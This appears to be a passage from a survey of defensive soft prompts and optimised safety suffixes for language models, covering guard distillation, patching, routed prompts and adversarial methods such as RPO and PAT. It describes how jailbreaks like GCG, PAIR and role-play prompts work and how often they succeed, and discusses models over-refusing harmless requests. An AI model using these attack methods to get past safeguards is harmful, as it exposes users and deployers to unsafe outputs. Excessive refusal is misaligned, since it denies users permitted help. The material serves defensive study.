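One can also use $\lambda$ to guide a search over tokens. Dherin and colleagues used it to add suffixes to the written prompt, and 10 of 11 candidates made of arbitrary tokens improved both rates on the test set. When they required the suffix to be fairly readable, 31 of 65 candidates improved both rates.

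## Training soft prompts on outputs, guard models and individual inputs

DRO trains a soft prompt using the model's hidden states, not the text of its answers. Most other methods start with a desired answer and adjust the soft prompt to make the model more likely to give it. They differ mainly in where the desired answers come from and whether every request gets the same prompt.

### Copying a model that has a guard

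Some deployers pair a chat model with a guard model, a second language model that reads the request and the answer and judges whether the answer is safe. If it isn't, the user sees a fixed refusal. The guard takes up memory, and the user has to wait for it to read the whole answer. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts to make a chat model imitate the pair, so that a phone wouldn't need the guard.

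Suppose the chat model writes the answer $y$, and the guard considers it safe with probability $s$. The pair then shows the user $y$ with probability $s$ and the fixed refusal $y_r$ with probability $1-s$. Training brings the soft-prompted model's distribution of answers, $q$, close to the pair's distribution, $p$. Nobody has to label the requests, because the guard supplies the judgment. There are two common measures of the distance, total variation and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

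$$D_{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_r|p(r)-q(r)|,\qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_r p(r)\log\frac{p(r)}{q(r)}$$

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to any set of answers. If it is 0.2, the two systems' rates of harmful answers can't differ by more than 20 percentage points, however harm is defined. KL divergence gives a looser limit, $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. Both limits bound only the difference from the guarded pair, so they don't protect against the guard's own mistakes.

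In an invented example, the guard's classification of a harmless request is uncertain, so the pair refuses the request 10% of the time and answers it 90% of the time. The table compares three soft-prompted models with the pair.

| Model refuses | Total variation | KL divergence | Loss used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

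The model that hardly ever refuses is closer to the pair in total variation than the one that refuses three times too often. KL divergence reverses the order because it heavily penalizes a model for almost never doing something the pair sometimes does.

The last column shows the loss that Alfarra and colleagues used in place of total variation, which is hard to optimize directly:

$$\mathcal L=-s\,\min\!\Big(0,\log\frac{q(y)}{s}\Big)-(1-s)\,\min\!\Big(0,\log\frac{q(y_r)}{1-s}\Big)$$

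Each term becomes zero once the model gives that outcome at least the intended probability. The loss is never smaller than the total variation distance in the example, so reducing the loss still limits that distance. But it ranks the three models in the same order as KL divergence, so it is only a rough substitute for total variation. The loss differs from KL divergence mostly when a model refuses too often. For the model that refuses 30% of the time, the KL term for the extra refusals is negative and cancels about half the penalty for the missing answers, whereas the same term in the training loss is zero.

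### Safety gains and false refusals

Alfarra and colleagues tested four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, they trained 100 vectors in a single pass over 10,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. A small version of Llama Guard 3 served as the guard model, and a larger version evaluated the results.

Llama 3 1B answered 71% of HarmBench requests safely on its own and 99% with the guard model. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 3B, the researchers report that the soft prompt improved safety by 20%. The soft prompt also added much less computation than the guard. Llama 3 3B needed 6.2 billion operations per token without protection, 6.8 billion with the soft prompt and 8.7 billion with the guard. Against a well-known role-play jailbreak, the soft prompt raised the share of safe answers from 37% to 77%.

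The size of the gain depends on the judge. The guard and the main judge were both versions of Llama Guard, so the soft prompt may have partly learned that family's standards. Granite Guardian, a safety classifier from a different family, rated 95.75% of Llama 3 3B's HarmBench answers safe without the soft prompt and 98.50% with it.

The two losses produced similar safety scores on HarmBench but different false refusal rates. On 2,000 prompts labelled safe, the 3-billion-parameter model refused 36.1% when trained with the total-variation loss and 84.6% when trained with KL divergence. The unprotected model refused 27.25%, and the guarded pair refused 35.9%. The credit for extra refusals could be one reason for the difference between the losses, although the experiments did not test this.

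The soft prompt trained with the total-variation loss also copied the guard's caution. In one example, the model declined to explain how hackers had distributed pirated films 25 years earlier. The paper presents this as a success, but many people would consider it a false refusal.

### Other trainable parts and other objectives

Alfarra and colleagues also used the total-variation loss to train LoRA adapters and steering vectors. Soft prompts gave the best safety scores at all seven learning rates tested, sometimes beating LoRA by more than 20 percentage points. The steering vector helped Llama 3 1B slightly and made Llama 3 3B less safe. However, they limited LoRA to the same number of parameters as the soft prompt, which is far fewer than people normally use, and compared 100 soft-prompt vectors with a single steering vector. The results therefore favour soft prompts when there are few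 trainable parameters, but don't show that they are better in general.

Two other objectives worked less well. Training the soft prompt to predict the dataset's text cut accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school math, from about 52% to 19%. Rewarding the model directly for answers that the guard rated safe preserved its math ability but hardly improved safety on HarmBench.

With a soft prompt trained by proximal policy optimization, a more elaborate reward method, Llama 3 1B's safety score was 75%, compared with 71% without any soft prompt. Training started from random vectors in front of the input, which had lowered the score to 49.75%, so most of the gain during training only made up for that drop.

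### Patching an old model with a newer one's answers

The desired answers can also come from another chat model. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, suggest that a developer could send customers a soft prompt that makes an old model behave like a safer one, without replacing it. Their "patch" for Llama-2-7B has 50 vectors and takes up less than 5 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model.

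Ideally, they would minimize the KL divergence between the safer model's next-token probabilities and those of the patched model. A commercial service may not reveal these probabilities, so they train on text instead. The patch first learns to reproduce the safer model's answers token by token. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, then refines it. If $y_w$ is the safer model's answer, $y_l$ the old model's answer, $\pi$ the old model and $\pi^+$ the patched one, the loss is

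$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^+(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi^+(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

A patch that changes nothing has a loss of 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, doubling the probability of the safer answer and halving that of the other reduces the loss to 0.63. Both stages were necessary in a test on toxic language, because imitation alone barely reduced toxicity and DPO alone made the text much less fluent.

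To test refusals, Arif and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on ordinary instructions, which made them compliant. They also fine-tuned a second version of each model on refusals as the safer reference. The compliant models gave unsafe answers to 68% to 70% of 320 HarmBench requests. A short written safety prompt reduced this to 28% to 57%, and the patch reduced it to 0%.

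A model that refuses everything would also score 0%, and the paper doesn't report how often the patched models refuse harmless requests. In all three cases, the patched model's perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to another language model, matched the reference model's to four decimal places. Both models therefore very likely gave the same answers, perhaps the same stock refusal each time. The result shows that a patch can copy a model trained to refuse, but not that it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

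The researchers tested general ability only for patches against toxic language. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the patch barely changed Llama 3 8B's score (66.0% before and 65.9% after), but lowered the score of Aya-23, a multilingual model, from 49.4% to 44.0%.

In their experiments, soft prompts also did less well against LoRA than against guard models. On Llama-2-7B, a LoRA adapter with 40 million parameters reduced average toxicity to 0.21, while the patch, with 0.2 million, reduced it to 0.24. An adapter with 2.5 million parameters matched the patch. The patch's main advantage was speed, since it slowed the model by 2.5%, while each adapter slowed it by more than 20%.

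Patches for different risks combine badly. Arif and colleagues trained a patch against toxic language, and the model then produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 43% of prompts. That share rose to 58% when they trained the same patch further against gender bias, and to 85% when they also trained it to refuse harmful requests. Averaging a toxicity patch and a bias patch gave 100%, the same as using no patch. A developer addressing several risks would probably do better to train one soft prompt on all of them together.

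### Interrupting a harmful answer

*The Safety Reminder* reports that vision-language models under attack sometimes begin a harmful answer and only later add a warning or refuse. It therefore inserts its soft prompt in the middle of the answer instead of before the request, so that the vectors can draw on both the request and what the model has already written.

In training, each harmful request comes with the beginning of a harmful answer, followed by four trainable vectors. The loss rewards a refusal after this interruption:

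$$\mathcal L_m=-\log p(\text{safe response}\mid\text{request, partial harmful answer, soft prompt})$$

For harmless requests, training inserts the vectors at a random point in a good answer, and a second loss rewards the model for continuing that answer. A third loss comes from the classifier, which is trained together with the prompt. During use, this classifier checks the hidden state every 16 tokens and inserts the soft prompt if it estimates the probability of harm at above 0.9.

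On three collections of harmful requests, this method did about as well as ordinary prompt tuning. It cut the average success rate of attacks against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 76.1% to 3.2%, while prompt tuning cut it to 3.9%. Its advantage over prompt tuning was much greater against images that an algorithm had altered to make the model comply. The table shows percentages.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-v2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
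|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defense | 94.2 | 91.7 | 95.4 |
| Attack success, prompt tuning | 61.8 | 22.3 | 53.0 |
| Attack success, Safety Reminder | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Harmless requests refused, no defense | 0.5 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Harmless requests refused, prompt tuning | 3.2 | 19.3 | 17.4 |
| Harmless requests refused, Safety Reminder | 1.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 |

The timing probably explains part of this. An altered image can defeat an ordinary soft prompt by making the model begin a harmful answer, because the model then tends to continue in the same way. The Safety Reminder's training examples all start after a harmful answer has begun. The classifier also helps, since LLaVA answered 9.1% of the requests in one collection without the classifier's training loss, compared with 1.4% with the full method.

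Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If each check independently had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, 16 checks would flag about 15% of them. In a test with 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, LLaVA's classifier caught 98.5% of the harmful ones, but about one in eight of the prompts it flagged was harmless. A false alarm doesn't have to end in a refusal, because the soft prompt is also trained to let good answers continue. The method slowed the models by about 10%, and the researchers did not test it against jailbreaks that optimize the text of a request.

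### Mixing prompts by type of harm

The Safety Reminder uses the request to decide when to insert a prompt, but the prompt is always the same. *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also varies the prompt's content. The paper first compares two simpler designs. A single prompt for all harmful requests raised Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3's share of safe answers from 54.0% to 91.5%, but many of these answers were uninformative refusals. With separate prompts for different types of harm, mixed to suit the request, the model gave better explanations and suggested lawful alternatives more often, but the share rose only to 71.0%.

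HiRoute combines the two designs. A small network, the router, reads the chat model's final hidden states for the request. It estimates the probability that the request is safe, and gives separate scores $p_1,\dots,p_4$ for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. Each category has its own soft prompt $P_k$, and the router mixes them:

$$P_{\text{mixed}}=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\alpha_kP_k,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{p_k}{p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4}$$

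Suppose a request to steal a customer's bank details scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 on four categories. Dividing each score by the total of 2.0 gives weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05. The model then receives the request, the mixed prompt of 5 vectors and a shared prompt of 15 vectors. Scores ten times lower would give the same weights, so a request that fits none of the categories still gets a mixed prompt at full strength. The shared prompt is meant to provide protection in such cases.

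Chen and colleagues first train the router on labelled requests. They then freeze it and train the prompts with DPO on 2,200 examples, updating the shared prompt and the category prompts in turn. All the prompts are present throughout, so they are trained to work as a mixture, unlike the patches that failed when averaged, which had each been trained to work alone. When the researchers trained the category prompts first and added the shared one later, Mistral gave safe answers to only 74.8% of harmful requests, compared with 93.2% under the normal procedure.

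If the router estimates a probability above 0.95 that a request is safe, the model answers without a safety prompt. Lowering this threshold to 0.50 meant that the model answered more requests without one, and the share of safe answers on a validation set fell from 95.0% to 82.0%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 48.0% to 50.5%.

The full HiRoute method raised the share of safe answers from 53.2% to 93.2% on average across three sets of harmful requests, while false refusals on XSTest rose only from 1.2% to 2.5%. If every safe answer to a harmful request counts as a refusal, discriminability rose from about 2.3 to 3.5. In the same comparison, discriminability was 2.2 with DRO, but unlike HiRoute, DRO had no gate to let safe requests through. Putting the same gate in front of a fixed soft prompt would show how much the mixture contributes to the low rate of false refusals.

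### Computing one vector for each request

HiRoute can only mix prompts that it has already learned. Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO), from Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, computes a new vector for each request in three steps:

1. The request passes through the first $N$ layers of the model, and DDPO reads the hidden state of its last token.
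2. A small neural network with 512 hidden units turns this hidden state into a new vector of the same size.
3. DDPO places the new vector in an extra position after the request, which the earlier layers have ignored, and the remaining layers process it with the rest of the input.

The model uses this same vector throughout the answer. Training changes only the small network, rewarding a standard refusal after harmful requests and a helpful answer after harmless ones.

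To choose $N$, Obidov and colleagues compute the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests in each layer and take the layer where it is lowest. In their five models, this layer was between 62% and 81% of the way through the network. The rule is somewhat crude because it ignores how much requests of the same kind differ. If harmful requests differ from one another as much as from harmless ones, a low cosine similarity doesn't mean that the two kinds are easy to separate.

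In their main ablation, the researchers trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer. They tested both versions on nine types of attack, including plain harmful requests, and on 500 harmless requests that sound harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, fixed vector | Attack success, DDPO | Harmless answered, fixed vector | Harmless answered, DDPO |
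|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.77 | 12.32 | 0.77 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.52 | 22.90 | 0.39 | 86.8 | 94.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.39 | 47.20 | 0.68 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.63 | 9.52 | 1.40 | 70.0 | 93.2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 71.20 | 79.32 | 0.97 | 99.0 | 95.6 |

In Vicuna, 47.2% of attacks succeeded with the fixed vector, compared with 0.68% with DDPO, while the two versions answered about the same number of harmless requests. In Llama-2, DDPO also prevented most false refusals. Without any defense, the model helpfully answered only 69.4% of the harmless requests, so the computed vectors must have moved some of them away from refusal.

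The fixed vector is a weak baseline, though. In three of the five models it apparently did worse than no defense, but this comparison is uncertain because the no-defense percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 230 prompts used per attack and may come from a different sample. A single vector may also be too little for a fixed prompt, since other methods use 50 or 100. Obidov and colleagues tried 5 and 10 vectors with DDPO and found no consistent improvement, but they report no such test for the fixed version. The ablation is therefore good evidence that one computed vector works better than one fixed vector, but weaker evidence against fixed soft prompts in general.

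### Prompt or classifier

It is debatable whether DDPO is still a prompt. Its vector has its own position in the input and affects later tokens only through attention, as a prompt does. Activation steering instead adds a vector directly to the hidden states of existing tokens. But in the paper's notation, the DDPO vector comes last in the input, so the model would predict the first word of the answer directly from it. This gives DDPO a more immediate influence on refusal than a prompt at the start of the input has.

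What the small network learns could also be very simple. It reads a hidden state from the layer chosen to separate harmful from harmless requests, and training asks it for one of two outcomes. It could succeed by producing one vector that causes refusal and another that causes compliance:

$$e(h)=\begin{cases}e_{\text{refuse}}&\text{if }h\text{ looks harmful}\\ e_{\text{answer}}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

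That would be a classifier combined with a form of activation steering. One could test this by replacing each computed vector with the average vector for harmful or harmless requests, whichever it resembles more. If the results stayed the same, the finer differences between vectors would be unnecessary. If they got worse, DDPO would be adapting to more about each request than whether it is harmful.

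HiRoute and *The Safety Reminder* both use explicit classifiers that can leave a request without any safety prompt. The classifier's contribution matters for evaluation, because a method that first detects harm should be compared with a plain detector that returns a fixed refusal, such as Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard. Obidov and colleagues compared DDPO only with other optimized prompts, so it is unclear whether inserting a vector is better than blocking the request.

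We can also learn little from the success of these methods about how written safety prompts work, though it does fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that models often distinguish harmful from harmless requests before they answer. A fixed prompt can use that distinction only through the model's own attention, while DDPO trains a separate network to detect it.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, by Saglam and Kalogerias, takes adaptation further still by adjusting the embeddings of the user's own words. Like a soft prompt, the method changes the input vectors, but it adds no prompt, and the adjusted vectors apply to only one request. It is therefore better described as optimizing the input than as learning a safety prompt. DDPO does most of its computation once, in training, and then needs only a small calculation per request, whereas this method has to start its optimization again for each new request.

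### Access to the model

Like all soft-prompt methods, these need access to the model's internals, and training also requires passing gradients through the model. HiRoute and *The Safety Reminder* also read hidden states, and DDPO both reads them and inserts a vector in a middle layer. Obidov and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender is the developer or deployer and has full access.

Soft prompts also need separate training for each model, because models differ in embedding size, and even when the sizes match, the same vector has different effects in different models. The training answers can be reused across models more easily. Arif and colleagues trained a patch for Llama-2 on answers from a safer version of Aya-23, and 8.3% of prompts then led to toxic text, compared with 18.3% when the answers came from a safer version of Llama-2. The model that supplies the answers can be one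 that is available only through a commercial interface, but the model being patched can't.

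## Searching for defensive tokens with gradients

A deployer who can only send text to a model needs a hard prompt. An algorithm can search for the prompt's tokens, which is similar to training a soft prompt but harder.

### Why text is harder to optimize than vectors

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, too many to try. Gradients are also less reliable for text because they predict the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, and another token's embedding may be so far away that the prediction is wrong.

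A simple way to find tokens is to train a soft prompt and then round each vector to the nearest token embedding. For most DRO prompts, this only returned the text that training had started from. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which rounding a well-trained soft prompt made it perform much worse.

Rounding after every training step has a different problem, which is that it can erase small updates before they add up. Suppose a token's embedding is at (0, 0), the nearest other token is at (4, 0), and each step moves the vector by (1, 0). Rounding sends the vector back to (0, 0) every time, so the prompt never changes. Wen and colleagues avoid this by also keeping the unrounded vector. They compute the gradient with the rounded prompt but use it to update the unrounded vector, which reaches (3, 0) after three steps and then rounds to the token at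 (4, 0).

They also found that hard prompts carry over between models better than soft prompts. They optimized prompts of both kinds to match a picture according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text, and then gave them to an image generator. On one collection of pictures, the generated images had a similarity to the originals of 0.70 with hard prompts and 0.41 with soft prompts.

### Ranking, testing and replacing tokens

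The defensive prompts in this section come from a different kind of search, which always works with real tokens. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used it to find prompts for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the prompt's $i$-th token and $e_w$ that of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss $\mathcal L$ by approximately

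$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx(e_w-e_i)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L$$

One forward and backward pass through the model gives the gradient, which is enough to rank every token in the vocabulary as a replacement. The algorithm then runs the model on the most promising swaps to compute their exact losses, keeps the best one, and repeats the process.

The invented example below shows why the exact test matters. The current embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −1).

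| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Exact change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| B | (1, 1) | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| C | (2, 0) | +0.5 | not tested |

The gradient ranks A first, but A actually makes the prompt worse, so the algorithm picks B.

The resulting text is often meaningless. The best prompt Shin and colleagues found for RoBERTa, an earlier language model, added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to each review. With this prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible prompt written by hand.

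AutoPrompt considers token swaps at only one position at a time. As Obidov and colleagues explain, the later Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) method draws candidate swaps from all positions and keeps the best one. GCG is a jailbreak method. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its response with words such as "Sure, here is". A defender can run the same search with a refusal as the target.

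A 20-token prompt has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. The algorithm keeps only the 256 highest-ranked tokens at each position, which leaves 5,120 swaps, and tests a random sample of them. The search can get stuck if no single swap helps but changing two tokens together would.

### Robust Prompt Optimization

A suffix that restores refusal under one jailbreak may fail under another. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, therefore include the attacker in the optimization. Their method, RPO, searches for a defensive suffix $s$ that makes refusal likely under the attack that currently works best. For a harmful request $x$ and the set $\mathcal A(x)$ of its jailbroken versions, the objective is

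$$\min_s\;-\log p(\text{refusal}\mid\tilde x,s)\qquad\text{where}\qquad\tilde x=\arg\min_{x'\in\mathcal A(x)}\;-\log p(\text{harmful answer}\mid x',s)$$

The expression on the right selects the attack, and the one on the left improves the suffix against it. The attack that makes the harmful answer most likely isn't always the one that makes refusal least likely, because the model can also give a response that is neither.

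RPO uses three attacks in training:

- GCG, which optimizes a suffix for each request.
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target model's answers.
- A popular hand-written jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character invented by Machiavelli.

Every 50 steps, RPO generates new GCG and PAIR attacks with the current suffix in place and selects the most effective one. The hand-written text stays the same. In this invented example, the loss is the negative log probability of a harmful answer.

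| Attack | Probability at the start | Loss | Probability after 50 steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 40% | 0.92 | 2% | 3.91 |
| PAIR | 20% | 1.61 | 15% | 1.90 |
| Hand-written | 5% | 3.00 | 4% | 3.22 |

RPO first trains the suffix against GCG, which has the lowest loss. After 50 steps GCG hardly works any more, so training switches to PAIR. This makes the suffix less likely to work against only one attack.

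Between selections, RPO updates the suffix one step at a time. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate how much each token replacement would increase the probability of refusal, and takes the top 256 for each position. It then measures the actual effect of 64 of the resulting candidates and keeps the best.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 20-token suffix on Llama-2-7B-chat for 500 steps, using 25 harmful instructions from AdvBench. The search tested about 32,000 suffixes and took a few hours on one GPU. They estimate that it needed about an eighth of the computation used to find a GCG attack suffix, which they attribute to the model's existing tendency to refuse.

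### Results on JailbreakBench

Zhou and colleagues then added the same suffix to requests to six models. The table shows the percentage of JailbreakBench attacks that succeeded without the suffix and with it.

| Model | PAIR | GCG | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82 → 16 | 58 → 0 | 79 → 70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen | 68 → 4 | 11 → 0 | 58 → 45 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
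| GPT-3.5 | 76 → 6 | 34 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4 | 50 → 6 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The PAIR results are the most impressive, since a suffix trained only on Llama-2-7B also protected models that were much less resistant to attack. But on GPT-4, a simpler defense that shows the model a few example exchanges reduced PAIR's success to 10%, compared with 6% for the suffix. With 100 requests, that difference could easily be due to chance.

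The GCG results are weaker evidence that the optimization itself helped. All four alternative defenses, including one that only rephrases the request, reduced GCG's success rate to 7% or less on every model. GCG suffixes evidently stop working when the surrounding text changes, so even 20 random tokens might have helped, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

The suffix did little against the hand-written jailbreak on Vicuna. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna had too little safety training for the suffix to strengthen. The selection step may also have contributed. The hand-written attack never succeeded against Llama-2-7B, so RPO probably seldom selected it or trained the suffix against it.

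### Why the gains shrink on HarmBench

HarmBench is a harder test. Mazeika and colleagues used it to evaluate 18 attack methods, and Zhou and colleagues chose the six text attacks with the highest average success. They had trained the suffix on two of these, GCG and PAIR. Of the other four, AutoDAN evolves hand-written jailbreaks, TAP rewrites requests in a branching search, the few-shot method generates attacks from examples, and PAP uses persuasion. The table again shows success rates in percent without and with the suffix. The averages for the four new attacks are calculated from the individual results.

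| Model | GCG | PAIR | Average of four new attacks | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 65.6 → about 18 | 50.3 → 32.5 | 43.0 → 31.9 | 48.0 → 29.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 31.9 → 6.7 | 9.4 → 5.0 | 4.2 → 2.0 | 9.7 → 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.6 → 9.3 | 36.3 → 29.4 | 21.1 → 18.0 | 27.2 → 18.5 |
| GPT-4 | 22.3 → 9.0 | 33.8 → 31.2 | 14.8 → 13.5 | 19.2 → 15.7 |

In every model except Vicuna, nearly two thirds of the total reduction came from GCG. On GPT-4, the suffix barely affected the four new attacks.

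Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to new attacks and new kinds of harmful request. But new attacks can't explain the results for PAIR, whose success rate fell from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 in JailbreakBench but only from 33.8% to 31.2% in HarmBench.

Differences in the requests explain part of the gap. HarmBench includes copyright violations and "contextual" requests, neither of which the 25 training instructions cover. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), contextual requests place the harmful aim in a realistic story or personal situation, which makes jailbreaks considerably more successful. But this probably isn't the whole explanation. Even if the suffix had no effect on these two categories and worked as well on all other requests as it did on JailbreakBench, the two categories would have to supply about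 91% of PAIR's successes against the undefended GPT-4 to account for the whole gap.

The benchmarks also used different judges. The JailbreakBench figures come from Llama Guard, which missed 60.9% of successful jailbreaks when Chao and colleagues compared it with human experts, while HarmBench's own classifier missed 12.7%. If Llama Guard missed the same share of successes with and without the suffix, both rates would be too low, but the relative reduction would be correct. It would exaggerate the benefit only if it missed a larger share with the suffix, for example because the model then surrounded harmful content with warnings. Running both judges on the same answers would show whether this happened.

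Both tests used attack prompts created without knowledge of the suffix, so the success rates are lower bounds. Zhou and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks and report only slightly higher success rates on JailbreakBench.

### What the theory guarantees

Zhou and colleagues claim that optimizing their objective guarantees better robustness, even on new requests and against new attacks. Their analysis gives each answer a reward from 0 to 1, higher for safer answers. For a request and an attack $\tau$, let $u_\tau$ be the lowest reward the attack can produce with the undefended model and $d_\tau$ the lowest with the defended one. The gain from the defense is the average of $d_\tau-u_\tau$ over all requests.

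The RPO paper states that the gain against an attack known in training is at least zero, because it defines the defense as the best possible response to that attack, which can't be worse than no defense. The guarantee therefore assumes that the search finds the optimum. But RPO tests only 64 candidates per step, and nothing ensures that its final suffix is the best one or even better than no suffix. The guarantee also allows a gain of exactly zero.

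A second result concerns new requests from the same source. The gain on $n$ training requests exceeds the true average gain by $\epsilon$ or more with a probability of at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. For 25 requests and $\epsilon=0.2$, this limit is 14%. But the calculation allows a separate best defense for every request, while RPO chooses one suffix for all of them after seeing the training requests. The standard correction for choosing among all possible 20-token suffixes gives, with 95% confidence, a margin of

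$$\sqrt{\frac{20\ln 32{,}000+\ln 20}{2\cdot 25}}\approx 2.05$$

The gain can't be greater than 1, so a margin of 2.05 is uninformative. The suffix may still work on new requests, but this argument doesn't show that it will.

The third result, for a new attack $\zeta$, has a more basic problem, because the guaranteed gain rises as the new attack gets stronger, although Zhou and colleagues say the defense may then become less effective. The paper's lower bound on the gain is the gain against the old attack plus the share of requests on which the new attack is stronger.

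The contradiction comes from how the paper defines the gain against a new attack. It subtracts $u_\zeta$, the undefended reward under the new attack, from $d_\tau$, the defended reward under the old one. This calculation doesn't measure how the defended model responds to the new attack. A stronger attack lowers $u_\zeta$, which increases the calculated gain even if the attack completely defeats the suffix.

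The proof in the appendix also contains an error. It first correctly derives

$$d_\tau-u_\zeta=(d_\tau-u_\tau)+(u_\tau-u_\zeta)$$

It then replaces the last difference with 1 if the new attack is stronger and 0 otherwise, and claims that the result is a lower bound. The following example has one request, with $u_\tau=0.6$ and $d_\tau=0.9$, so the gain against the old attack is 0.3.

| New attack | Undefended reward $u_\zeta$ | Gain as the paper defines it | Claimed lower bound |
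|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Weaker | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The gain is below the supposed lower bound in both rows. With several requests, Zhou and colleagues add up the gains but average the extra term, which can hide the error for stronger attacks but not for attacks that are weaker on every request. They explicitly say that the result covers these weaker attacks.

The final theorem covers both new requests and new attacks, and its extra term is even larger. The term is $np$, where $n$ is the number of requests and $p$ is the probability that the new attack is stronger on a random request. With 25 requests and $p=0.1$, this adds 2.5 to a gain that can't exceed 1. The average of the zeros and ones in the proof is $p$, not $np$.

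A weaker claim is correct, which is that a new attacker can't force a lower reward from the defended model if the old attacker could already have used every method available to the new one. This doesn't cover attacks that use a new method, so the case for RPO against those attacks depends on the experiments.

### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar method, PAT, at about the same time. PAT trains a 15-token defensive prefix while an opposing search trains a 20-token attack suffix. The model receives the prefix, the harmful request and the suffix, in that order.

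Each round first updates the attack to make a compliant answer more likely, then updates the prefix. The attack minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}=-\log p(\text{compliant answer}\mid\text{prefix, harmful request, attack suffix})$$

and the prefix minimizes

$$-\alpha\log p(\text{helpful answer}\mid\text{prefix, harmless request})-(1-\alpha)\log p(\text{refusal}\mid\text{prefix, harmful request, attack suffix})$$

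The first term is meant to prevent the prefix from making the model refuse everything. In this invented example, it changes which of two prefixes the search selects.

| Prefix | Refusal loss | Loss on harmless requests | Total, $\alpha=0$ | Total, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes refusal of everything | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 2.05 |
| Causes refusal of harmful requests only | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

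Mo and colleagues used 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and took the refusals from the model's own answers to the plain requests. The harmless examples were 100 questions people typed into Bing. They ran 100 rounds and tested 512 candidates per update, drawn from the top 256 tokens at each position.

The harmless examples have two weaknesses. Ordinary search questions seldom sound dangerous, so training on them does little to discourage refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Attack suffixes appear at the end of every harmful example but no harmless one, so training could partly optimize the prefix to trigger refusal when strange text follows the request. PAT also worked against readable attacks, so sensitivity to strange text can't explain all of its success.

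On Vicuna-7B, a smaller weight $\alpha$ gave better protection but lower scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Longer prefixes brought attack success close to zero, but very long ones could reduce the model's usefulness.

### How well PAT works

Mo and colleagues trained separate prefixes for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. In their main test, the attackers didn't know the prefix, which the researchers consider realistic because a deployer can keep it secret. They also tested attackers who knew the defense and the model's parameters. The table shows attack success in percent.

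| Model and attack | No defense | PAT | PAT, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 92 | 1 | 23 |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN | 72 | 5 | 37 |
| Vicuna-7B, PAIR | 79 | 1 | 21 |
| Vicuna-7B, TAP | 55 | 2 | 18 |
| Llama-2-7B, GCG | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 60 | 1 | 15 |
| Llama-2-7B, TAP | 47 | 1 | 13 |

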